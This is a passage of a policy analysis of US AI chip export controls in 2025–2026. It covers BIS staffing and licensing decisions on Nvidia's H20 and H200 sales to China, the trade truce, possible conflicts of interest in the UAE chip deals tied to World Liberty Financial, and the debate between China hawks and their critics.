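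The first two acting heads of BIS seemed likely to take a harder line. James Rockas and Robert Burkett had both contributed to the Commerce chapter of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the federal government. The plan proposed putting China in the same export category as Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). Trump had disavowed the plan, and specialists doubted he would go that far. In March 2025 the Senate confirmed Kessler by 54 votes to 45, according to ExecutiveGov's *Jeffrey Kessler Confirmed as DOC Under Secretary for Industry, Security*. He was a trade lawyer who had worked on the trade side of Commerce in Trump's first term, and he promised "muscular enforcement" of export controls.

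The post of assistant secretary for export administration, who chairs the Advisory Committee, has been harder to fill. Trump nominated Landon Heid, a China hawk who said he wanted BIS to fight a "continuous battle every single day" to keep restricted technology from China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Suggests 50% Rule for Entity List* (2025). Later that year Trump withdrew the nomination without explanation. Chris McGuire, who had helped design Biden's controls, called this "very concerning," Freifeld reported for Reuters. An acting official held the post in spring 2026, and a new nominee, Abby Warren, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee that July (Warren, *Opening Statement of Abby Warren*, 2026).

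| Post | Early 2025 | December 2026, or latest known |
|---|---|---|
| National security adviser | Mike Waltz | Marco Rubio |
| Secretary of state | Marco Rubio | Marco Rubio |
| Treasury secretary | Scott Bessent | Scott Bessent |
| White House AI and crypto adviser | David Sacks | Sacks left in March 2026 |
| Commerce secretary | Howard Lutnick | Howard Lutnick |
| Under secretary, head of BIS | James Rockas, then Robert Burkett (both acting) | Jeffrey Kessler |
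| Assistant secretary for export administration | Landon Heid nominated | Abby Warren nominated |
| Assistant secretary for export enforcement | David Peters, confirmed later in 2025 | David Peters |

BIS also lost many experienced staff below these posts. Matt Borman, who had led the drafting of the export controls on Russia, left in early 2025. William Reinsch, a former head of the bureau, said of him, "He holds the place together." Transport Topics reported that by spring 2026, 10 of the 12 most senior jobs in the licensing and rule-writing branch had changed hands, and the office that worked with allies was empty. A person familiar with the bureau told its reporters that many who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked.

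### Five decisions in 2025

BIS imposed the license requirement on the H20 in April, the same month Feith lost his job. His firing didn't stop the administration from closing a gap that Biden's officials had left open for over a year. In May BIS also restricted sales to China of electronic design automation software, which engineers use to design chips.

By mid-July the administration had reversed both decisions. BIS lifted the software restrictions on July 2, according to S&P Global (2025), and on July 14 Nvidia said the government had assured it that H20 licenses would follow. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that Commerce had "made the right call" in April and should "hold the line." Lutnick instead confirmed that sales would go ahead. BIS had still not issued any H20 licenses at the end of July, according to sources cited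 in Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025). The licenses came in August, along with the deal for 15 percent of the proceeds.

Beijing then discouraged the sales. Its regulators asked Nvidia whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that outsiders could exploit, and warned Chinese firms about buying it, according to *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that October that the US and Chinese governments had together cut the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market from 95 percent in 2022 to virtually zero.

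Huang also wanted to sell China chips from Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and Trump considered raising this with Xi Jinping at their meeting in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. Rubio told Trump that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centers. Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also opposed the sales, according to unnamed officials in a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Magzter as *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia's Push to Export AI Chips to China*. Facing "nearly unified opposition," Trump decided not to raise the subject. He said afterward that he and Xi had discussed Nvidia's access to China in general but not Blackwell, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025). His statement supports the officials' account of the outcome, but not necessarily their account of who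 persuaded him.

The Busan meeting did produce a concession on a different export control, the affiliates rule of September. Heid had suggested a 50 percent ownership rule in April, and by August BIS had spent months drafting one. Kessler championed it, even though career staff had warned him that it would be hard to implement, according to Transport Topics. Soon after BIS issued the rule, China announced sweeping limits on rare earth magnet exports and cited the rule as part of its justification. Trump and Xi then agreed to a one-year truce, and BIS suspended the rule for a year. A person familiar with the bureau disputed this account of the rollout, including the staff warning.

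In November, Trump began to weigh sales of the H200, which is stronger than the H20 but older than Blackwell. Lutnick said that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers," would make the final decision himself, and understood Xi "the best," according to Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). Trump announced his approval in December, with 25 percent of the price to go to the government. The H200 looks like a compromise between what Huang had asked for and what the advisers had rejected in October. The payment did not address the advisers' objection, because it does not make the chip less useful to Chinese data centers.

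BIS turned the announcement into a regulation on January 15, 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. By then the decision to sell the chip had been made, and officials could argue only about how many to sell and on what conditions. Peters told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China by February 24 (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)).

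Even cabinet members describe the resulting policy differently. In November 2026 Bessent said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not get any Nvidia chips "above H100s," according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026). By then BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of H200s, the H100's more capable successor, for China. Bessent may have been speaking loosely or referring to the policy before December 2025. But if the treasury secretary can't state the limit accurately, licensing officers and exporters will struggle to know what the president wants.

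### Export controls in the trade talks

Rare earths are metals used to make powerful magnets for cars, electronics and weapons, among other things. China dominates their processing, and in 2025 it showed it could hurt American manufacturers by restricting exports. The reversals of July 2025 came after trade talks in Geneva and London, and some policy experts told S&P Global that Washington had in effect traded the controls for renewed supplies. Tahra Hoops of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the United States was "being forced to trade away export controls" because it had no domestic source of materials its chip industry needed.

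The best argument for the administration's approach is that if a shortage of magnets can stop American factories within weeks, delaying a rule about subsidiaries is a small concession for a truce, and BIS can bring the rule back later. Nazak Nikakhtar, an advocate of strict controls on China, defended Kessler along these lines. "There's a time for everything," she told Transport Topics, adding that massive geopolitical issues were framing the whole relationship with China. The administration also limited its concessions by refusing to discuss Blackwell and keeping its warning to companies that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips could violate US export rules.

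Security officials and their allies in Congress object partly to exporting the chips. Moolenaar called the prospect of Chinese companies training AI on H20s a "strategic threat." They also have reason to worry about the precedent. A control meant to keep computing power from a rival's military has to stay in place however good the offer, so the government can't bargain with it. If Beijing learns that Washington will trade security measures for magnets, it has a reason to restrict magnets whenever it dislikes a new measure. The affiliates rule is the clearest example so far. Within about six weeks, China had retaliated and BIS had suspended the rule for a year. When the year was up, BIS extended the suspension by only about two months, which would make sense if it wanted to keep the rule available for the next round of talks.

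The truce seems to have affected more than the one rule BIS formally suspended. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, noted in July 2026 that BIS had added no entries to the Entity List since October 9, 2025. It had added 463 in 2022 and 465 in 2023. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised those totals, but it can't explain a drop to zero. Curi and Caputo, who checked the government's published notices in November 2026, also found no additions in more than a year. Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding back listings for more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek. Lutnick had told senior White House officials that new controls would intensify the trade war, according to a New York Times report cited in Rogelberg (2026), *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*.

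These reports don't establish that Beijing asked for a freeze on listings. US officials may have decided on their own not to risk the truce, in which case the United States gave up more than the truce required.

Chip licenses were also a weak concession. Beijing held back purchases of both the H20 and the H200, perhaps to protect Chinese chipmakers or to wait for a better offer, so the licenses probably earned Washington less goodwill than they would have if Beijing had been eager for the chips. The lack of sales also limited the damage to security, but that may not last.

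### Compared with 2021 to 2024

The Trump administration often announced decisions before it was ready to carry them out, whereas Biden's officials worked on their plan for more than a year before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule. In May 2025, BIS said it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule. By spring 2026 Commerce had withdrawn its latest attempt at a replacement, and BIS didn't formally remove the old rule until November 2026. BIS says it never enforced the rule, but for those 18 months companies had to rely on a press release to know that a published regulation didn't apply.

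Control over licensing moved up to a few people. A former senior official told senators in February 2025 that staff were printing out applications that all the departments had already agreed on, so that Rockas could decide them personally. The official called this a violation of ECRA, and BIS did not respond to requests for comment. Kessler later got a computer system that lets him block any license, and Lutnick often demanded the final say, according to Transport Topics. The person familiar with the bureau denied the claim about Lutnick. Kessler's staff also had trouble getting permission to attend meetings with other agencies, sources told Marine Link. When officials from other departments warned Kessler about Megaspeed, he reportedly replied, "That's a decision for the secretary."

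Companies' access changed too. Alarmed executives phoned Sullivan after the 2022 rule came out, whereas in 2025 Huang made Nvidia's case to Trump before the decisions were made. Kessler told BIS staff to limit their contact with industry, but told companies that complained about delays to call him. Reinsch writes in CSIS's *Management Matters* that the one reliable way to get action on a license is for a senior executive to meet Kessler in person. That suits a company like Nvidia much better than a small sensor maker. This arrangement also leaves BIS knowing less about the products it controls, since, according to Reinsch, its technical advisory committees have gone dormant. He stresses that his complaint is about management, not policy, and many people who want stricter controls share it.

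Biden's controls had gaps and often came late, but nearly every change tightened them, so companies could guess the policy's direction. Under Trump, companies had to plan for both a ban and its reversal. Even exports to friendly countries slowed. The Semiconductor Industry Association calculated that its members' licenses for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. The person familiar with the bureau pointed out that chips for allies need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist, so these may have been the harder cases.

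Trade with China mattered to both administrations, but much more to Trump's. Biden's officials issued the October 2023 rule a month before Biden met Xi, whereas Trump used his meeting with Xi to suspend a rule.

### The president or the people around him?

The evidence mostly suggests that Trump has decided the direction of policy. Kessler pushed for the affiliates rule in 2025 but, according to The Information, hurried H200 approvals in 2026. Lutnick opposed Blackwell sales in October 2025 and publicly deferred to Trump on the H200 a month later. Neither man had changed jobs, but Trump had made a truce with Xi and decided to sell the chip. In February 2025, before Kessler was confirmed, Meghan Harris, who had worked on Trump's first NSC staff, predicted aggressive export controls. But she said Trump might loosen them if American companies complained about losing too many sales to China.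 "We experienced that in his first NSC," she told Export Compliance Daily.

Advisers could still change the result when they agreed, as they did over Blackwell. The NSC staff under Biden was good at getting departments to agree before a question reached the president, so the cuts and firings probably made such agreement rarer. It is less clear whether a stronger staff would have stopped the H200 sale. Trump would have heard better-organized objections, but he had already heard similar ones about Blackwell from Rubio.

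The licensing delays are due more to Lutnick, Kessler and the loss of experienced staff. But the practice of sending routine applications to top officials began under Rockas, before Kessler arrived, and the White House has defended it, with spokesman Kush Desai saying that the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" decisions were over. So the centralization was at least partly the administration's policy.

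The listing freeze is the most disputed case. Bessent and other officials blame Commerce. If Caputo and Curi's sources are right that Lutnick held up curbs Trump had approved three times, export policy in 2026 was in some ways looser than the president wanted. But Republicans who dislike the policy have an obvious reason to blame someone other than Trump. Representative Brian Mast blamed Lutnick's subordinate Kessler instead, calling him "the one that's guilty," according to Raw Story's *GOP leader calls out Trump official as 'the one that's guilty'* (2026). Trump himself said on November 16 that he had no plans to replace Lutnick, who had "done a very good job" (Political Wire's *Trump Says He Has No Plans to Fire Lutnick* (2026)). Presidents often defend officials who have embarrassed them, but such praise would be unusual for someone who had ignored three of the president's decisions.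 Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026), and senators can ask him then what Trump told him to do.

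## Did conflicts of interest affect the 2025 Gulf chip deals?

Trump, who personally controls chip policy, had a clear conflict of interest in the 2025 chip deal with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but it is much harder to establish whether it changed the decision. Four days before the 2025 inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, reportedly agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of the Trumps' cryptocurrency firm. That May, the administration agreed in principle to let the UAE buy about 500,000 advanced AI chips a year, some of them for a company that Tahnoon chairs. Nobody has published evidence of an explicit exchange of the investment for chips.

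### What the two countries were promised

During Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, the UAE unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that Tahnoon chairs, is developing the first gigawatt with Nvidia and other American firms. About a fifth of the 500,000 chips planned for the UAE each year would go to G42, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Law in Action's *How AI Capital Flows to U.A.E*. Most of the rest would go to American companies' data centers in the country. In Saudi Arabia, the main buyer was Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. AMD, Amazon, Google, IBM, Oracle and Qualcomm also took part in the Gulf agreements.

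These volumes were only planned, and the buyers still needed export licenses. On November 19, 2025, Commerce authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them. For G42, 35,000 chips was about a third of the yearly amount discussed in May. Humain had said earlier on November 19 that it planned to buy 600,000.

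BIS went much further for the UAE in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies receive AI chips there without a license. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. BIS also promised to look favorably on chip license applications involving MGX, an investment company that Tahnoon also chairs. Before exempting more companies, the commerce secretary must consult Rubio in both of his posts, but doesn't have to consult the Defense Department.

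Neither G42 nor Humain appears to have published how many chips it has received. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more processors, with the first phase due to start by the end of the year. The processors would use 84 megawatts of power, 50 of it for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). G42's deliveries will be harder to track from now on, because license records won't cover purchases that don't need a license.

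### Why officials distrusted G42

According to the Journal, Biden's officials had largely blocked Tahnoon's efforts to get AI hardware because they feared the technology would reach China. G42 had close ties to Huawei, which helped build its infrastructure. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report, says that officials had considered adding G42 to the Entity List. It also cites a Financial Times report that Biden's intelligence officials believed the firm had supplied technology that China used to improve its missiles.

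G42 promised to give up its Chinese holdings in return for access to American technology. Another Abu Dhabi investment firm then took over G42's China fund. The Democrats' report treats the transfer as an attempt to hide G42's ties to China, though it may also have been the simplest way to keep the promise.

In an August 2026 letter, Senator Warren cited another Journal report of intercepted communications showing that China hoped to use G42 to steal American technology (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). That is evidence of what China wanted but doesn't establish that G42 was willing to help. Still, officials had these worries before Tahnoon had any known business with the Trumps, so the crypto deals can't have caused them.

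### The two crypto deals

Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with the property developer Steve Witkoff and his sons. Trump chose Witkoff as Middle East envoy that November. According to an April 2025 New York Times investigation, a Trump family entity owned 60 percent of the firm and was entitled to 75 percent of certain revenue from coin sales (reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*).

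In the first deal, Aryam Investment 1 agreed to buy its 49 percent stake. (This conflicts with the Times' figure of 60 percent Trump ownership in April, so either the sale went through in stages or the website the Times used was out of date.) Eric Trump signed the agreement. Of the first $250 million, $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million was set to go to entities linked to the Witkoffs, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026).

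G42's chief executive and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board, according to the Senate Democrats. So the head of a company seeking American chips was helping to oversee one that was making money for the president's family.

The second deal involved USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. A stablecoin's issuer takes in a dollar for each token, usually puts the money into safe assets, and earns interest on it. MGX used $2 billion of USD1 to buy a stake in Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The Trumps stood to gain from the interest, not the $2 billion itself, for as long as Binance held the tokens instead of cashing them in. Bloomberg estimated that a 4 percent return would produce $80 million a year, with about $30 million going to the Trump family.

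The dates below come mostly from the Senate Democrats' report and the New York Times timeline in World Trade Scanner's *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment*. The last business entry comes from a Journal report relayed in The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026).

| Date | Business | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Aryam is set up about a week after Witkoff's trip to the UAE | Witkoff, already chosen as envoy, meets Tahnoon on that trip |
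| January 16, 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49 percent of World Liberty | |
| March 2025 | MGX announces its Binance investment; World Liberty announces USD1 | Tahnoon meets Trump; Sacks receives an ethics waiver; a Treasury-led panel clears G42's investment in the US chipmaker Cerebras |
| May 1, 2025 | Witkoff's son Zach announces that MGX will pay Binance in USD1 | |
| May 13–15, 2025 | | BIS rescinds the diffusion rule; the UAE chip agreement follows |
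| May 29, 2025 | | The Securities and Exchange Commission drops its lawsuit against Binance |
| October 2025 | | Trump pardons Binance's founder |
| November 19, 2025 | | Commerce authorizes chips for G42 and Humain |
| July 10, 2026 | | BIS exempts G42 from chip licenses |
| August 2026 | The Journal reports that Tahnoon and co-investors hold 49 percent of the parent of World Liberty's planned bank | Regulators had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier |

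### Which ethics rules bind whom

The main federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for executive branch employees to work on a specific official matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances or those of a spouse or minor child. It covers envoys and part-time advisers, so it applied to Witkoff and Sacks. It exempts the president and vice president, as Trump has noted.

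The Constitution's foreign emoluments clause, which is usually read to cover the president, forbids federal officeholders to accept payments or gifts from foreign states unless Congress consents. Lawsuits brought under the clause during Trump's first term ended without a Supreme Court ruling on what it covers. Bribery law also applies to presidents, but in 2024 the Court gave them broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

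The conflict-of-interest law is poorly suited to the suspicion about Witkoff, which is that the Emiratis paid for a favor. More chips would directly help G42, but even if Witkoff still owned part of World Liberty and helped negotiate the chip agreement, a prosecutor would have to show that the agreement directly affected World Liberty or another of his interests. The law also doesn't count the finances of adult children such as Zach Witkoff. A bribery case would require evidence of an exchange. Separate ethics regulations require officials to stay out of some matters involving close relatives or business partners unless they get clearance, but violations usually lead to discipline, not prosecution.

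The concern about Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, was that looser limits on chip exports could raise the value of his AI investments. On March 31, 2025, he received a waiver, which the law allows if an official's superior finds a financial interest too small to be likely to affect the official's work. Sacks and his investment firm, Craft Ventures, then sold their remaining stake in an AI company, according to Raw Story's *Exposed*, which summarizes the Times investigation. A waiver lets an official lawfully work on matters that affect a financial interest the official still holds. The waiver is not evidence that Sacks acted for personal gain.

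### The denials

World Liberty denies any connection between its investors and chip policy. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that any such claim about the $500 million deal was "100% false." An earlier spokesman, David Wachsman, told the Times that no investor or partner had ever asked for political favoritism and that the firm would never consider it. FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026) reports that Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said MGX chose to pay in USD1 and that Binance gave it no special treatment.

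A White House spokeswoman told the Times in 2025 that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that "there are no conflicts of interest." But the trust still benefits Trump, so it doesn't remove his financial interest. The White House repeated its denial in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

Trump said that month that he knew "nothing" about World Liberty, according to Basis Desk's *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role* (2026). That can't be literally true, since he announced the company's launch in a livestream. But if he meant that he didn't know in May 2025 who had bought the stake, that would be the strongest defense available, because a payment can't influence someone who is unaware of it. The sale was secret at the time, and when Fortune asked that May whether G42 was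 an investor, Eric Trump refused to name the backers.

A person close to Witkoff told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Witkoff, as envoy, was briefed on the G42 negotiations but was not involved in them. This conflicts with the Times's report that Witkoff and Sacks both pressed for the agreement. Sacks has publicly rejected accusations that his government work served his investments.

### Would the UAE have got the chips anyway?

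The Times found that some of the same people were negotiating the stablecoin and chip deals at the same time, but it found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in exchange for the other. The timing alone adds little evidence of a link, because a new administration makes many of its big decisions in its first few months, and almost any deal the Trumps made around the inauguration would have come shortly before some favorable policy. Tahnoon's involvement in both deals is also unsurprising, because he runs Emirati national security, G42 and MGX. The overlap on the American side is stronger evidence, since the Witkoffs and Trumps could have turned down Tahnoon's money.

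The Senate Democrats list ten policy actions that helped the UAE. A fair test would also count the decisions that went against the UAE and the favors Washington did for countries with no stake in World Liberty. Some of the listed actions also helped many others, such as rescinding the diffusion rule, which removed chip caps for most of the world, as Nvidia and the cloud companies had wanted.

Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same authorization as the UAE's G42 in November 2025, though nobody has reported a Saudi purchase of a large stake in World Liberty. This suggests that the UAE didn't need the crypto deals to get its first 35,000 chips. The comparison is rough, however, because the Trump family licenses its name to real estate projects in Saudi Arabia.

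The administration also had ordinary policy reasons to approve the sales. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as part of "Compute Diplomacy," a policy of using access to American chips to build alliances. The UAE had pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) mentions Emirati money for American data centers and chip factories. Refusing the sales also risked leaving the market to Chinese suppliers, a concern already raised in the debate over Biden's diffusion rule.

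These reasons explain the administration's desire for a deal better than they explain the deal's terms. According to Raw Story's summary, the number of chips under discussion rose from 100,000 to 500,000 a year during the talks. Some senior officials asked whether Washington was demanding enough in return, and suggested that Trump press the UAE to cancel military exercises with China. The Emiratis' preferred version had won by mid-May, according to the Times timeline. Business Standard's *A tale of two deals* reports that the business ties worried some of the administration's staff.

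Overruling such objections is not strong evidence of a private motive. Trump also approved H200 sales to China, a bigger security concern, after advisers had raised similar objections to selling it Blackwell chips. A president who likes selling chips and distrusts career officials might well have accepted the Emirati terms even if he had no personal stake in them. The Times timeline also includes the April 2025 firing of NSC officials who opposed the UAE deal, but the reported reason was disloyalty.

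The UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which began in February 2026, is a more specific explanation for the July 2026 rule. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that BIS praised that help, and the Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the chip access as a reward. The war began too late to explain the 2025 agreements, and it doesn't explain very well why BIS singled out MGX, an investment company, for favorable treatment. Warren's August letter cites a Politico report that the White House had overruled career staff who warned of security risks. Warren also pointed out that the UAE, unlike every other country in the trusted category it joined, belongs to none of the international export control groups.

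### What the inquiries have found

Most of the official inquiries so far are requests from Democrats who lack the power to compel answers. In February 2026, Reuters (2026) reported that Warren and Senator Andy Kim had asked Treasury Secretary Bessent whether the government needed to review Aryam's purchase on national security grounds. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), five senior Democrats asked the Republican chairmen of their committees to question officials under oath about what they knew of the payments and when they knew it. At a House hearing in July, Representative Bill Keating asked Kessler whether he had discussed the UAE chip controls with Witkoff, and Kessler declined to say. In August, Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks wrote to Lutnick about the financial conflicts surrounding the new rule (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove,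 *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests*, 2026).

Senator Warren put Trump's own gain from the World Liberty stake sale at $263 million (Warren 2026, *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*). But as of early December 2026, no court, prosecutor or full congressional committee appears to have made a public finding on whether the payments affected chip policy.

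A lawsuit filed on October 22 may get further. A shareholder of Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin, sued Trump, Steve Witkoff and World Liberty on Circle's behalf, alleging that the two Emirati deals violated the emoluments clause. *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026) reports that World Liberty says it follows all US laws. The watchdog group CREW also argues that Trump is violating the clause in *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses* (2026). The shareholder must first show that Circle lost something, and FintecDaily notes that one large order for USD1 doesn't prove that on its own. If the judge lets the case proceed, the shareholder's lawyers could demand documents showing who in the White House knew about Aryam's purchase before the chip agreement.

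## Who are the China hawks and their opponents, and what do they argue?

Complaints about the Gulf deals came mostly from Democrats, but the wider dispute over selling chips to China divides both parties. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to rival countries much as it can block arms sales. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, sponsored the bill. According to Lawfare, Trump's AI adviser criticized it, conservative influencers attacked it, and the national security establishment praised it.

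### Two mixed coalitions

The China hawks in Congress include Republicans such as Mast and John Moolenaar and Democrats such as Elizabeth Warren and Raja Krishnamoorthi. Krishnamoorthi wanted tighter controls before the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026). Former officials from the Trump and Biden administrations agree with the hawks, including Jake Sullivan, Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin. Tobin worked on China at the NSC under both presidents. When the second Trump administration allowed H20 sales, a group of security experts and first-term Trump officials wrote to Lutnick that the decision was "a strategic misstep," Phenomenal World (2025) reports.

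Their allies outside government want strict controls for different reasons. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), whose China program director appeared in Inside AI Policy's *China hawks rally behind House action on tougher export controls* (2026), is mainly concerned with military and strategic rivalry. American Compass, a conservative group that favors tariffs, wants to ban sales of advanced AI chips to China and end China's normal trade status. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and several AI safety groups worry about who will control the most powerful AI systems.

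The hawks' opponents are at least as divided as the hawks. A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn." Trump's advisers supported some limits. David Sacks attacked Biden's diffusion rule in May 2025 but also called for "aggressive steps" against diversion to China. That July, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the best chips must remain controlled but that this did not mean "cutting everything off from China." Advocates of engagement want a shorter list of restricted technologies. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* suggests combining competition with cooperation on issues such as AI governance. Some scholars doubt the aim of the controls itself.

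### What would the chips do for China?

Sullivan told The Wire China in 2025 that the most advanced AI systems would bring military and intelligence advantages that America "should never surrender." Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House panel in April 2026 that selling China cutting-edge chips was like selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race (Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026)).

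Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, calls the military rationale for the export controls "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves." He told The Wire China that China's military will use AI whether or not the H20 is on sale, and that the controls are really about ordinary commercial AI. Nvidia says commercial chips are no more of a threat than jetliners or pickup trucks.

Ball is probably right about many individual military systems. An army can run a targeting program on far fewer chips than an internet company buys, and smugglers or Chinese factories could supply them. The hawks have a better argument about the most capable systems, which take enormous numbers of chips to train and run, but it holds only if the controls slow China's leading AI developers.

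There is fairly good evidence that export controls constrain China's AI development. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice president of Tencent's cloud unit, as saying in May 2025 that the company's most severe problem was its limited supply of chips. CSIS thinks that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China.

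The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) replies that the country that spreads a technology through its economy gains the most from it, even if another country developed it first. It adds that China can make up for missing chips with its own hardware and more efficient software. The first point is a weaker objection to chip controls than it seems, because spreading AI also takes chips. Wang expected tighter controls to widen the gap in AI adoption too. The second point is stronger, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise argues that hardware controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. Most hawks can accept that and still value a delay, which matters more the faster AI improves.

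The value of American chips to China also depends on how many chips China can make itself. Lutnick told legislators in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far below its demand. BIS later approved more than four times that number of American chips for Chinese buyers. Tobin called such sales a "bridge" from China's present shortage to self-reliance. But Sacks criticized Biden's rules that summer for assuming China couldn't make enough chips to export.

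Supporters of sales say that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology, and that a ban helps Huawei. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Beijing identified chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago and is buying American chips while it builds its own industry. If so, sales are unlikely to make China give up on self-reliance, though they could still slow its chipmakers by taking some of their customers.

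### What do the controls cost?

Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so losing a large market could weaken their next products. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the largest American makers of chipmaking tools, have argued that US restrictions hurt their ability to compete with foreign rivals. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), by former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt, argues more broadly for protecting the chip industry from new limits. The NDAA is the annual defense bill, to which hawks want to attach chip restrictions. Nvidia adds that the controls have cost the public billions of dollars in tax revenue.

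The research argument is stronger for the toolmakers than for Nvidia, which had enough cash in February 2026 to invest $30 billion in OpenAI. Hawks also doubt that the revenue would last. In a survey question summarizing both sides, American Compass (2026) gave as one reason for a ban that China would never let an American company control its market.

The risk of Chinese retaliation is harder to dismiss, because China's limits on rare earth magnets helped persuade Trump to suspend the affiliates rule in 2025. Beijing objected again in July 2026, when legislators added three chip measures to the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Sullivan answers that the controls "should not be up for negotiation," which would leave American factories to cope with any shortage that retaliation caused.

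Matt Axelrod, who led export enforcement under Biden, told The Wire China that Washington had always denied China's charge that it used export controls for economic leverage. Bargaining over the controls in the 2025 trade talks will make that charge harder for American diplomats to deny, including to allies they ask to give up sales for the sake of security.

Those allies have already given up a lot. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, called China "the golden market" and said Tokyo could accept losing the profits but not a conflict with the United States. A person familiar with the negotiations said Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was willing to threaten the Dutch and Japanese. Raimondo explained that she had to make "damn sure" China couldn't buy the same goods from Japan, South Korea or Europe. Her explanation is fair, and Suzuki says Japan also had its own reason to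 act: keeping China from developing AI for military use.

Both sides cite smuggling, skeptics as evidence that the controls don't work and hawks as evidence that they need better enforcement. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was "no evidence" of diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said in his written testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

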